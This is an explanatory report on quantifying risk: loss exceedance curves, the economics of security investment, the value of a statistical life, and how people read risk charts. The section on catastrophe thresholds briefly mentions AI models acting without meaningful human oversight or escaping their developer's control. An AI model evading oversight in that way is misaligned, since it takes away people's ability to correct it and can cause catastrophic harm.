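Evans and Verlander would replace the tolerance line with a rule of minimising expected disutility. The analyst assigns every possible loss a number for how bad it would be, then averages those numbers over the loss distribution. This makes decisions consistent, but someone has to supply the numbers. Decision analysts often make disutility grow exponentially with the loss, as e^(L/R), where L is the loss and R is a sum of money that reflects how much risk the company is willing to bear. Smith (2004), in *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk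 Attitudes*, reports that the decision analyst Ronald Howard typically found R to be about a sixth of the book value of a firm's equity when he interviewed top executives.

A point on a tolerance curve also implies a value of R. *Interpretation of the Risk Tolerance Coefficient in Terms of Maximum Acceptable Loss* shows that if L is the most an executive would risk losing at odds of 1 in 20, however large the possible gain, then R is about L/3. The 3 is approximately the natural logarithm of 20, and for any other probability p, R is L / ln(1/p). By this formula, the example company's 5% tolerance at $10m implies an R of $3.3m, its 0.5% at $100m implies $19m, and its 0.01% at $1bn implies $109m, so no single exponential function fits all three points.

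Heavy tails cause a worse problem. The average of e^(L/R) is infinite for any uncapped lognormal loss, so the register would count as infinitely bad whatever the company did about it. A tolerance curve doesn't have this problem. The FAIR Institute adds that utility functions are hard to estimate for one person and harder for a committee, and that senior managers won't hand a big decision to a formula.

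Defenders of the line can also reply that it was only meant to start a discussion. Airmic says that exceeding a risk limit typically triggers action by management, and Boultwood wants the person responsible for the risk to alert senior leaders, who then decide what to do. If the line is used this way, an inconsistent result for two subsidiaries leads only to an unnecessary meeting. The reply is weaker for risks that stay under the line. A loss curve that runs just below the tolerance curve throughout triggers no discussion, even if its expected loss is three times that of another curve that also stays below it. Leaders therefore need to look at the loss curve and the expected loss even in years when nothing crosses the line.

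## How is a safeguard valued by the change it makes to the curve?

A company whose risk exceeds its tolerance has to decide which safeguards to buy. It can value each one by simulating its losses with and without the safeguard, then comparing the reduction in losses with the safeguard's cost.

### Two runs on the same draws

Both runs should use the same random numbers. In the simulated year described earlier, a draw of 0.21 produced an outage (risk A) that cost $2.3m. Suppose the company tightens its access controls so that fewer staff can change live systems or read customer data, and this halves the probability of an outage from 0.30 to 0.15. The same draw of 0.21 is now too high for an outage, so the safeguard saves $2.3m in that year. It saves nothing in most other years. The average saving over all the years is the fall in expected annual loss.

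Using fresh random numbers for the second run would add a lot of noise. If the access controls also halve the probability of B, the data theft, they save about $0.58m a year on average. With different random numbers in two runs of 10,000 years each, the estimated saving would have a standard error of about $0.6m, mostly because one run happened to contain more severe incidents than the other. If both runs use the same random numbers, the severe incidents are identical and cancel out, which cuts the standard error to about $25,000. The program has to draw a loss size for every risk in every year, even when the event doesn't happen. Otherwise, preventing one event would shift all the later draws and the runs would no longer match.

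The usual measure of value for money is the return on a control:

return = (fall in expected annual loss − annual cost) / annual cost

The access controls cost $0.4m a year, so their return is (0.58 − 0.4) / 0.4, or 45%. The company is also considering segmentation, which divides its network so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the rest. Segmentation costs $1.8m a year and halves the probability of C, the severe incident.

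| | No new safeguard | Access controls | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual cost | none | $0.4m | $1.8m |
| Expected annual loss | $4.03m | $3.45m | $2.60m |
| Return on the control | – | 45% | −20% |
| Chance of a loss over $10m | 4.0% | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| Chance of a loss over $100m | 0.77% | 0.77% | 0.39% |
| Chance of a loss over $1bn | 0.026% | 0.026% | 0.013% |

(The probabilities are for at least one single loss of that size. Those for yearly totals are slightly higher.)

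Segmentation saves $1.43m a year, less than it costs, so a company that looked only at the return would reject it. But it brings the chance of losing more than $100m below the 0.5% that the executives accept, while the access controls barely change that chance. Even segmentation doesn't quite bring the chance of losing more than $1bn down to the 0.01% tolerance.

The two criteria give different results because expected loss counts every dollar equally, whether it is saved on a routine outage or in a year when the company is close to bankruptcy. The access controls' return comes from preventing frequent, moderate losses, and the company was already within its tolerance for those.

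### Paying more than the expected saving

Segmentation costs about $0.37m a year more than it saves on average. One reason to pay the difference is that a very large loss can cause further losses that the register leaves out, such as expensive emergency borrowing or cancelled projects. Segmentation cuts the chance of a loss above $100m by about 0.39 percentage points, so it would break even if each such loss caused about $95m of these further losses.

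The expected saving is also uncertain. Halving C's probability would save about $2.65m if the upper bound of C's loss interval were $1bn instead of $500m. With the Pareto distribution, the saving would be about $0.9m if losses were capped at $1bn and $3.5m if they were capped at $100bn. A return of −20% is therefore a weak reason to reject segmentation. The access controls deal with more common losses, so their return depends much less on the tail.

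The company's owners may see it differently. An investor with small stakes in hundreds of companies can absorb the failure of one, and may prefer each to maximise its expected profit. Employees and lenders can't spread their risk as easily, and harm to customers isn't included in the register.

### Gordon and Loeb's 37%

The best-known theory of how much to spend on security uses expected loss alone. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, consider a company protecting one set of information. An attack succeeds with probability v if the company spends nothing more, and with probability S(z) if it spends z. L is the cost of a breach multiplied by the probability of an attack, so the expected loss without further spending is vL. The expected net benefit of spending z is

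(v − S(z)) L − z

The company should keep spending until an extra dollar reduces the expected loss by only a dollar. Gordon and Loeb assume that S falls smoothly as spending rises, with each dollar reducing it by less than the one before. They analyze two types of formula, S = v / (αz + 1)^β and S = v^(αz + 1), where α and β describe how productive the spending is. In both, the best amount to spend is always less than 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss.

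The best amount to spend is often much less. Suppose L is $400,000, v is 50%, and spending $100,000 would halve the chance of a successful attack, with S = v / (z/100,000 + 1). The expected loss without any spending is $200,000, and the best amount to spend is about $41,000, or 21% of that loss. Spending this amount lowers the chance of a successful attack from 50% to 35%.

In the second family, very vulnerable information can be too expensive to protect. If L is $400,000 and α is 0.00001, spending anything is worthwhile only when v is between about 10% and 70%.

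The limit of 37% of expected loss isn't a general law, although Active Cyber (2026) still describes it as a typical limit on security spending. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, considers threats that a fixed sum can remove completely, which makes it worth spending more. He shows that the best amount to spend can approach 50% of the expected loss under Gordon and Loeb's assumptions, and 100% if one smoothness condition on S is relaxed.

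Gordon and Loeb also assume that the company already has some security, so new spending has no fixed costs, and that it is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about the average outcome. They exclude catastrophic losses because risk neutrality is unrealistic for such losses, and they note that a more risk-averse company should spend more. Segmentation costs 63% of C's expected loss, but the 37% limit doesn't apply because segmentation is a single large purchase against a potentially catastrophic loss. The access controls cost 34% of the expected losses from A and B, which is below the limit.

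### How much do controls reduce losses?

Both returns assume that the safeguard halves the frequency of an event, but companies rarely have good evidence for such a figure. The FAIR Institute acknowledges that risk managers have lacked defensible estimates of how much an investment reduced risk.

Insurers and brokers have some of the best data because they can compare what companies say about their security with later claims. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* matched companies' questionnaire answers to a year of claims starting in November 2020. For each control, it divided the chance of a claim or reported incident among companies without the control by the chance among companies with it. A ratio of 2 would mean companies with the control were half as likely to have a claim or incident.

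The highest ratio was 5.58, for tools that automatically enforce secure settings across a company's systems. Tools for managing administrator privileges on individual computers scored 2.92. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, scored 1.44 when companies used it broadly, but 0.85 when the question covered only administrator accounts.

These ratios can't be used directly in a simulation. The highest one compares the 96% of companies that had the control with the 4% that didn't, and companies that lack such a common control probably have other weaknesses. The analysts tested each control separately and warn against multiplying the ratios, because companies with one control tend to have others. Multiplying the ten highest ratios would imply that a company with all ten controls was almost 2,000 times less likely to have a claim than a company with none.

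The broker's more recent figures are smaller. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that organisations that regularly rehearse their response to a breach are 13% less likely to have a material cyber event. Rehearsing doesn't itself keep intruders out, but Marsh's Tom Reagan, quoted in Reinsurance News, says planning also encourages good security behaviour and better use of other controls, which may explain much of the 13%. Marsh McLennan also found that each 25% increase in the share of computers running endpoint detection and response (software that looks for attacks on individual machines) was associated with a further 10% fall in the likelihood of a breach. If those reductions compound, going from no coverage to full coverage would cut the likelihood by about a third.

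*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024), a review of 18 studies of real organisations and systems, includes a clearer example of confounding. In a study by Cyentia and the incident-response firm Arete, 69% of ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. Multi-factor authentication doesn't obviously help a company recover its files, so the companies that used it were probably better run in other ways too.

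Across the 18 studies, reducing the number of systems exposed to attack and installing security updates quickly had the most consistent results. None was a randomised trial of the kind used in medicine. How well a company ran a control seemed to matter more than whether it had one. In a study of Microsoft accounts, multi-factor authentication cut the risk of compromise by 99%, far more than the broker's ratio for whole companies suggests.

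Confounding can even make security look harmful, because companies often buy it after an attack. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, analysed survey answers from 993 Israeli firms. In a simple regression, each extra control was associated with a 2.3 percentage point increase in the chance that a firm had had to deal with an attack in the past year.

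To get around the problem, Gandal and colleagues used a government security directive from 2017. Firms that had fully implemented it had probably strengthened their security before the year covered by the survey. When the researchers compared these firms with those that knew of the directive but hadn't fully implemented it, the result reversed, and each extra control lowered the chance by 4.7 percentage points. For the riskiest firms, adopting six basic controls, including strong passwords and up-to-date software, cut the chance from 80% to 42%.

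That is close to the halving assumed for the register, but the estimate's standard error implies a 90% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 74 points for the 38-point fall. The method also assumes that implementing the directive affected incidents only through the controls, although a more vigilant firm might differ in other ways. The survey counted failed attacks as incidents, and only about a tenth of firms with an incident reported any harm, so the study can't show how much money the controls saved.

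A company can test its own controls instead. Shaffer and Voicu warn that ordinary security logs make controls look too effective because they leave out the attacks that nobody noticed. If a control stops 70% of attacks and fails to detect the other 30%, the success rate calculated from its logs will be close to 100%. Simulated attacks avoid this problem because the testers know how many they launched. If an analyst starts with no view about a control and it blocks 14 of 20 simulated attacks, the updated estimate of its block rate is about 68%, with a 90% interval of roughly 51% to 83%. The Monte Carlo simulation can draw a block rate from that range for each simulated year. But such tests mostly use known techniques, and real attackers may use new ones.

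Some vendors present modelled savings as results. The figure in Resilience's *Edge Clients Reduced Extreme Cyber Loss Exposure by More Than $1 Billion* (2026) is the total fall in clients' 99.7th percentile losses as estimated by the company's own models, not an observed reduction in losses. Adding percentiles across clients also has the problem described earlier, since clients are unlikely to all have their worst years at the same time.

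With evidence this weak, it helps to work out how effective a safeguard needs to be. The access controls pay for themselves if they cut the frequency of outages and data thefts by at least 34%. Segmentation has to cut the frequency of severe incidents by 63% to pay for itself, but by only about 36% to meet the tolerance at $100m.

### Insurance and the retained curve

Insurance changes how much of each loss the company pays, but not the loss curve itself. The retained curve shows what the company still pays. Suppose a policy covers the part of any single loss between $20m and $100m. The company pays the first $20m and anything above $100m, and the insurer pays the part in between, up to $80m.

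With the policy, a loss has to exceed $180m before the company itself pays more than $100m. The chance of that is about 0.43% a year, compared with 0.77% without the policy, so insurance also meets the tolerance at $100m. At $1bn, it cuts the chance only from 0.026% to 0.022%.

The policy would pay out about $1m a year on average. If the insurer expects to pay out 60% of its premiums in claims, it would charge about $1.6m, roughly $0.65m a year more than the company expects to get back. Segmentation costs $0.37m more than it saves and also prevents incidents, so it is better value on these figures. But the policy's benefit depends on the loss being covered and the insurer paying, not on an untested claim that a safeguard halves the risk.

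Segmentation can look better if the company also buys insurance. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) describes how security spending changes the distribution of losses and therefore the premium. If the insurer gave full credit for segmentation, the premium would fall by about $0.77m. The company would also save $0.97m on the losses it retains, for a total of $1.74m, almost as much as segmentation costs. An insurer that couldn't verify the improvement would probably give a smaller discount.

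Scholars disagree about whether insurers make their customers safer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) finds that the best-performing quarter of large US cyber insurers paid out a much smaller share of their premiums in claims than the market as a whole. It argues that accurate pricing can't explain the whole gap, and that choosing customers carefully, requiring controls and giving security advice also help. But an insurer that chose safer customers would have fewer claims even if it prevented no attacks. The paper also notes that most scholars doubt insurers reduce harm, partly because insurance can encourage crime by making victims more able to pay.

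### When more information is worth buying

Before buying a safeguard, a company can pay for a test or better data. The value of information is how much it improves the expected result of the decision, so information that couldn't change the decision has no financial value.

Suppose the company thinks the access controls are equally likely to cut the frequency of outages and data thefts by 50% or by 20%. After costs, the company would gain $0.18m a year if the cut is 50% and lose $0.17m if it is 20%. Buying the controls without a test has an expected gain of about $6,000. A perfect test would let the company buy them only if they work well, which raises the expected gain to $90,000. Such a test is therefore worth about $84,000 for a one-year decision, and more if the company would keep the controls for longer. An imperfect test is worth less. If the two possibilities were 40% and 60%, the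 company would buy the controls either way, so the test would be worth nothing.

For segmentation, a better estimate of how likely a severe incident is might be the most useful information. If the annual probability were 1.2% instead of 2%, the company would already meet its tolerance at $100m. But severe incidents are too rare for the company to estimate this probability quickly from its own records, so it would need data from many similar companies.

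## Can deaths and irreversible harm share one axis with money?

So far, the curve has measured the company's own losses in money. If the company's plant or product could kill people, the analyst also has to decide whose losses to count and whether to convert deaths into dollars.

### The company's loss and everyone's loss

An event can cost a company and society very different amounts. A fine costs the company money, but the government receives it. When customers leave for a competitor, the competitor gains much of what the company loses. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK government's guide to appraising its own projects, excludes taxes and subsidies from social costs because they only move money around, and the same reasoning applies to fines. Its preferred approach is to count the proceeds of fraud as a loss to society, so a ransom would stay on a curve of social losses.

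Harm to outsiders appears on the company's curve only if the company pays for it. *Risk Models as Mediating Artifacts* (Salas-Guerra, 2026) criticises FAIR for leaving out whatever an analyst can't translate into money. A death therefore appears in a FAIR analysis as a lawsuit, a fine or lost sales.

Suppose the invented company is worth $1bn. Under limited liability, victims and creditors can't claim the shareholders' other property, so the shareholders' curve drops to zero at $1bn even though the register includes larger losses. If the company had to pay $14.2m for each death (the US government's figure, explained below), 71 deaths would bankrupt it, so an accident that killed 100,000 people would look no worse on the shareholders' curve than one that killed 100.

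Lawyers call a defendant who can't pay damages "judgment-proof". The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that a company in this position has too little reason to take care. Suppose a company that can lose at most $1bn has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 2,000 people, a harm of $28.4bn at $14.2m per death. A safeguard that halved that chance for $5m a year would prevent an average of $14.2m of harm a year but save the company only $0.5m, so a company that looked only at its own expected loss wouldn't buy it.

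Limited liability can even give a company a financial reason to choose the design that risks the larger disaster. Suppose a company can lose at most $1bn, and one design has a 1% chance of causing $1bn of harm while another has a 0.5% chance of causing $20bn. Choosing the second halves the company's expected loss, from $10m to $5m, but raises the expected harm to everyone from $10m to $100m. Executives may care about the victims or fear prison, but the company's loss curve includes neither concern. Compulsory insurance helps if the insurer covers the full harm and charges careful companies less, though no insurer can cover unlimited losses. Safety regulation doesn't depend on whether the company could pay afterwards, so regulators need a curve of the harm to everyone.

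### The value of a statistical life

Governments convert deaths into money using the value of a statistical life, which is the total people would pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying, they would together pay $14.2m to prevent one death on average. The value is the individual payment divided by the individual reduction in risk.

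Economists often estimate it from wages. If workers accept an extra 1-in-10,000 annual chance of dying for an extra $1,420 a year, the value is again $14.2m. But dangerous jobs differ from safe ones in other ways that affect pay, and workers may misjudge the danger. The alternative is to survey people about what they would pay. HM Treasury would do this only where good evidence from actual behaviour is missing, because the answers are often biased or inconsistent.

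The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), updated in March 2026, sets the value at $14.2m for analyses with a base year of 2025. The department's first figure, adopted in 1993, was $2.5m, according to *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (2008). The present method comes from *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013*, which used $9.1m and told analysts to also test $5.2m and $12.9m. Scaled to today's figure, that range would be about $8m to $20m.

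Britain calls its measure the value of a prevented fatality. Transport Scotland's *Cost per casualty by severity for GB (£) at 2022 prices* gives £2,411,659 for each person killed on the roads, in 2023 prices despite the title. That was about $3m at the time, compared with a US figure of $13.2m for the same year, so a death would sit more than four times as far along the money axis on an American curve as on a British one.

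No one pays these amounts. For example, the UK government put the value of preventing all 145,571 injury accidents reported in Great Britain in 2012 at about £10.6bn, but noted that this wasn't the actual cost of the accidents. A finance director deciding how much cash to hold needs an estimate of compensation and legal costs instead.

### Arguments over conversion

The main argument for putting a monetary value on deaths and irreversible harm is that people already trade safety against money. The US transport department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* cites their choices of jobs and products as evidence. Organisations also make this trade whenever they reject a safeguard as too expensive. HM Treasury argues that leaving that value out of an appraisal would in effect treat safety as worth nothing.

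A common value also helps a company save more lives for the same money. Suppose it spends $30m per expected death prevented at one plant and $3m at another. Moving $30m from the first plant to the second would add one expected death at the first but prevent ten at the second, as long as more safeguards are available there at $3m per expected death prevented.

Critics object that the monetary value assigned to a death comes from what people would pay to avoid small risks, and shouldn't be applied to certain deaths. Someone who would pay $142 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of death would probably not accept $14.2m to die. HM Treasury agrees that its figure "is not the value of a life" and says it isn't meant for emergencies or rescues.

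This objection matters less for estimating the expected annual loss than for placing a disaster on the horizontal axis. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year of a disaster that kills 10,000 people at random in a population of 100 million. Each person's annual risk is 1 in 10 million, and at the US rate each would pay $1.42 a year to remove it, or $142m in total. That is a reasonable estimate of the expected annual loss. Placing the disaster at $142bn on the axis is a stronger claim, because it treats 10,000 deaths at once as exactly as bad as losing $142bn. The amount people would pay to reduce their own small risks is little evidence for that, since it leaves out the disaster's effects on the survivors.

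Consent is a separate problem. A worker who takes extra pay for dangerous work has agreed to the risk, at least if the worker had other options. People living near a chemical plant may never have agreed to the risk they face, and they receive no money when an analyst puts a monetary value on it.

Willingness to pay also rises with income, so using each person's own figure would put a lower monetary value on poor people's deaths. Governments avoid this within a country by using one average for everyone. Averages still differ between countries, so a multinational that used local values could lower its measured risk by moving a dangerous plant to a poorer country.

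Some philosophers hold that lives and money are incommensurable, meaning that no sum is better than, worse than or equal to a life. The usual reply is that every safety budget implies an exchange rate. But a parent who works late for overtime pay hasn't set an hourly price for time with a child, and a hospital that can't afford a treatment hasn't judged the patient to be worth less than the treatment costs. Comparing implied rates can reveal inconsistent spending, but it doesn't show which rate is right. HM Treasury itself doesn't convert everything into money. Departments typically assess defence projects by what they achieve for their cost, without putting a monetary value on peace.

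### Thresholds that pair deaths with damage

Definitions of catastrophic AI risk often set one threshold for deaths and another for money. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, covers risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1bn in property damage, in a single incident. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), limits this to incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. An earlier version, described in a California State Assembly committee analysis, had the same $1bn threshold but set the other at more than 100 people.

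In August 2025 the AI developer xAI (2025) said it would focus on requests that posed a risk of more than 100 deaths or over $1bn in damages from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), a proposal for assessing such company policies, defined catastrophic risks as those that could cause 10,000 deaths or $100bn in economic costs. Dividing the money by the number of people gives an apparent exchange rate:

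| Threshold | People | Money | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, earlier version | over 100 killed or seriously injured | over $1bn | $10m |
| SB 53, as enacted | over 50 killed or seriously injured | over $1bn | $20m |
| xAI, August 2025 | over 100 killed | over $1bn | $10m |
| *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* | 10,000 killed | $100bn | $10m |

The rates are close to the US value of a statistical life, but none of these authors is committed to them, because the limits are joined by "or". Suppose an incident kills 40 people and destroys $900m of property. At $20m a person, the total harm is $1.7bn, yet the incident falls below both of SB 53's limits. A legislature that wanted to apply an exchange rate would have set a limit on the sum. With "or", it can choose each limit for separate reasons, such as which events would alarm the public.

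Reading SB 53 as an exchange rate also has odd results. The law counts a serious injury the same as a death, while Transport Scotland values a serious road injury at £271,003, about a ninth of its value for a death. California's legislators would also have doubled the value of a life when they replaced 100 people with 50. xAI would have done the same when its December 2025 framework adopted the state's definition, although it was probably just complying with the law. Its June 2026 framework (xAI (2026)) gives neither a number of deaths nor a sum of money.

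### Losses without a limit

A company can recover from most of the losses in its register and continue much as before. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, warn that some harms from AI could be irreversible or global, such as those from AI-enabled biological weapons or loss of control over autonomous systems. Other dangerous industries improved by learning from their accidents, but a harm of this kind might leave no chance to do so. Extinction would leave no later years in which to recover. An annual extinction risk of 0.1% adds up to almost 10% over a century.

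The economist Martin Weitzman examined how to value extreme losses in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). His "dismal theorem" starts from the standard assumption that money matters more to people who have less of it. If c is future consumption divided by today's, an extra dollar in the future is worth c^(−η) times as much as one today, where η measures how quickly a dollar's value rises as consumption falls. When η is 2, a dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone whose consumption has fallen to a tenth of today's level. Leaving aside any preference for having money sooner, the expected value of a guaranteed extra dollar in the future is the probability-weighted average of c^(−η) over all possible outcomes.

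Suppose each tenfold fall in consumption makes an extra dollar worth 100 times as much. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, a 0.1% chance that it falls to a hundredth, a 0.01% chance that it falls to a thousandth, and so on. These outcomes add 1, 10 and 100 to the average value of an extra dollar, measured relative to its value today. Each later outcome adds ten times as much as the one before, so the average is infinite. Weitzman showed that estimating the variability of future growth from limited data produces a tail heavy enough to make the average infinite. Taken literally, the result means that society should give up almost everything it has today to guarantee a tiny amount in the worst futures.

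The infinite mean losses found in some cyber data came from fitting a tail with no cap. Weitzman's infinity would remain even if money losses were capped at the world's total wealth, because it comes from how badly people would need the last of that wealth.

Weitzman didn't think society should spend without limit, so he avoided the infinite answer by putting a floor under consumption, based on something like the value of a statistical life for civilisation as a whole. In the example, a floor at a hundredth of today's consumption gives an average of about 12, and a floor at a thousandth gives about 122. The result depends mostly on the floor, whose value nobody can observe.

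His best-known critic, William Nordhaus, pointed out that the theorem needs both a heavy tail and a value of consumption that rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. He found the second assumption implausible because it would justify paying almost any price to remove a tiny chance of catastrophe. Robert Pindyck showed that once that value has an upper limit, a heavy tail doesn't necessarily justify more spending than a lighter one. Both criticisms remove the infinity, but the result is still sensitive to the worst outcomes because someone has to choose the limit.

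Extinction doesn't fit Weitzman's model well, because the model measures the value of extra consumption to people who are still alive. Multiplying eight billion deaths by $14.2m gives about $114 quadrillion, roughly a thousand times the world's annual output. Nobody could pay that, so the figure no longer estimates what people would pay. It also leaves out everyone who would have been born later. Yet a 0.01% annual chance of extinction would add more than $11 trillion to the expected annual loss, far more than everything else in the calculation.

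As with the uncapped Pareto, the exceedance curve is still usable when the expected loss has no finite value. If the axis counts deaths, extinction is its right-hand end, at about eight billion.

### The effect of discounting

Discounting gives less weight to costs and benefits the further away they are. It divides an amount t years ahead by (1 + r)^t, where r is the annual discount rate. Discounting barely changes the value of next year's losses but greatly reduces that of permanent harm. A permanent loss of $1bn a year is worth about $29bn today at a rate of 3.5% and $67bn at 1.5%. An analyst placing an irreversible harm on a money axis therefore has to choose a discount rate as well as a price.

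Britain's current discount rate is 3.5% for the first 30 years. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report for the Treasury, breaks this down into 0.5% for preferring benefits sooner, 2% because people are expected to grow richer, and 1% for catastrophic risk. The UK government explains that a higher catastrophe term implies consuming more now because disaster may come later. That makes sense for a railway that a disaster might destroy, but much less for a project meant to prevent the disaster, because a greater danger would reduce the value placed on the project's future benefits.

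Freeman and Groom recommend a lower discount rate for projects, such as pandemic preparation, that protect society against severe shocks. It would start at 1.5%, compared with 3% for ordinary projects, and both rates would fall over time. A benefit in 100 years would count for about 34% of its full value in a protective project and 8% in an ordinary one. They recommend a separate analysis of social welfare for effects more than about 125 years away. Their recommendations are not Treasury policy.

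Britain already discounts health effects at a separate rate of 1.5%, so the exchange rate between health and money changes over time. A health benefit 30 years from now counts for about 1.8 times as much, relative to money, as the same benefit today. Freeman and Groom would convert health into money year by year and then discount both at the same rate. If the money value of health rose by 2% a year, their method would give nearly the same results, but the rise would be visible.

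The research centre CETEx argues in *How should the UK government be changing its approach to discounting* for setting the preference for earlier benefits to zero, because any positive figure favours people alive now over those born later. Without any discounting, a permanent loss has no finite total unless what was lost would eventually have ended anyway. Discounting can't make the infinite value in Weitzman's calculation finite, because dividing it by any finite number leaves it infinite.

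### Keeping deaths and money apart

An analyst can avoid choosing an exchange rate between deaths and money by drawing one curve for money and a separate F-N curve for deaths. Each curve can have its own tolerance, and readers can see how many people might die without needing to know the official monetary value of a death.

Separate curves don't show whether the deaths and the financial losses happen together. A 1% chance of 100 deaths and a 1% chance of losing $1bn could be the same disaster or two different ones, and a government planning its emergency services would want to know which. The simulation should record both deaths and financial losses for every simulated year, so that the analyst can report the chance of exceeding both limits in the same year.

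Separate curves also don't show whether a safeguard that prevents deaths is better than one that prevents damage. Suppose two safeguards cost the same, and each year one prevents one expected death while the other prevents $15m of property damage. The second is slightly better if a death is valued at $14.2m, but the first is better at $20m, near the top of the range described earlier. Showing the break-even value of $15m per death lets the people responsible make that choice openly.

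Multi-attribute utility, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), gives every combination of deaths and damage a single score. The simplest version scores deaths and damage separately, then adds the weighted scores. Unlike a fixed price per death, it can give the thousandth death more or less weight than the first.

Adding separate scores for deaths and money assumes that how bad one is doesn't depend on the other, which people may reject. For example, one coin toss might lead to either 100 deaths and $1bn of damage or no harm at all, while another leads to either 100 deaths or $1bn of damage, but not both. Adding the scores rates the two tosses equally. Someone who thinks it is much worse to suffer both harms at once needs an extra term for the combination, and the analyst has to ask more questions to set it. The extra term makes the exchange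 rate between deaths and money more flexible but doesn't remove the need for one.

Under a fixed constraint, the organisation first rejects any option whose chance of killing people is above a limit, then compares the costs of the rest. This suits risks to people who never consented to them, because no profit can justify an exception. The limit can't be zero, though, and a rigid one can distort spending on safety. If the limit is one fatal disaster in 10,000 years, a company at 1.1 disasters in that period must pay whatever it costs to reach 1.0, but has no reason to go on to 0.1, even if that would be cheap. The middle band of the British safety scheme lessens this problem, because the duty to reduce risk continues below the limit.

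For risks to the public, it is reasonable to set a limit on the deaths curve and use the value of a statistical life to choose among safeguards that meet the limit. Extinction needs a separate limit. Official values of a statistical life don't help set that limit, because they come from choices about small personal risks.

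## What do boards and executives understand from a simulated loss curve?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether company directors read loss exceedance curves correctly. The closest evidence comes from experiments on other people, mostly members of the public and paid online workers. Some also comes from specialists who present such curves to boards. Participants in the experiments made good decisions with an exceedance curve after some practice, but cumulative curves badly misled some readers about the average.

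### Experiments with curves and dots

Ibrekk and Morgan (1987), in *Graphical Communication of Uncertain Quantities to Nontechnical People*, compared nine ways of drawing an uncertain quantity. Participants, who were well educated but had little or no technical training, estimated the mean, the probability that the quantity would exceed a given value, and the probability that it would fall between two values. The best display depended on the question. A cumulative curve, which is an exceedance curve turned upside down, severely misled some participants about the mean when shown alone. Participants with a rusty knowledge of statistics did no better than the others.

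The mean is hard to find because nothing on the curve marks it. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the median, which a reader might mistake for the mean. For the invented company, the median loss is zero and the mean is $4.0m.

Ibrekk and Morgan recommended drawing the cumulative curve directly above a density plot, whose height shows how likely each value is, and marking the mean on both. But in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020) tested four kinds of display on online workers, each with and without the mean, and found that adding it had small biasing effects. They warn that readers may overlook uncertainty when a design emphasises the mean. For a board, it may be safer to give the mean in a sentence beside the curve.

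*Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) reports the experiment closest to a board's task, in which 408 online workers decided when to arrive at a bus stop. Participants earned coins for time well spent and lost them for waiting. Each person made up to 40 decisions with one type of display and learned the result after each. Some saw only the most likely arrival time, while others saw a sentence with a probability, an interval, a density plot, an exceedance curve or a quantile dot plot. A quantile dot plot shows a distribution as equally likely dots, such as 50 dots that each represent a 2% chance, so the reader can count dots instead of judging areas.

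With a 50-dot plot, people's decisions were worth 97% of the best possible payoff on average, five percentage points more than when they saw only the arrival time. The exceedance curve did nearly as well, and it beat the density plots and intervals that many designers consider simpler. A sentence stating when the passenger still had an 85% chance of catching the bus helped little, although the 60% and 99% versions worked almost as well as a 20-dot plot. A single probability can't suit every decision, which is a reason to give a board several points from the curve.

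Fernandes and colleagues think their findings may carry over to other fields, but directors get much less practice than the participants did. With the best displays, people's decisions improved by about five percentage points over the experiment as they saw the results of their choices. A board may see its loss curve once a year, and it will probably never find out whether a 0.78% chance of losing more than $100m was right. The bus passengers in the experiment also didn't have to weigh an outcome a thousand times worse than a normal one.

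Rare losses are also awkward to show with dots. A 50-dot plot can't represent a 0.78% chance, because each dot is 2%. A plot with 1,000 dots would put about eight above $100m, which are easy to count. But *When(ish) is My Bus?* (Kay, Kola and colleagues, 2016), which introduced these plots, tested far fewer dots. People's probability estimates varied somewhat less than with density plots (the variance was about 1.15 times smaller), but that advantage disappeared when the researchers put more dots on a phone-sized screen, which has less room than a printed board paper.

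### Experiments with heat maps

Heat maps don't do well in experiments either. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments with 2,699 people in the UK. In the first, participants saw hypothetical flood risks on one of three matrix designs or in a short paragraph. People shown the usual matrix could generally read off a risk's likelihood and impact, averaging 6.8 out of 8 on basic questions. They did much worse at comparing risks, averaging 7.6 out of 18. People who read the paragraph averaged 7.2 on the same comparison questions, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

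The labels were part of the problem. Each step up the scale meant a fivefold increase, but the usual labels are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. In the second experiment, labels of 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 raised the average comparison score from 7.6 to 10.4, even though the researchers had told both groups that the steps were fivefold. That improvement is several times larger than the gap between the matrix and the paragraph. An organisation that keeps its heat map could relabel the scale in an afternoon.

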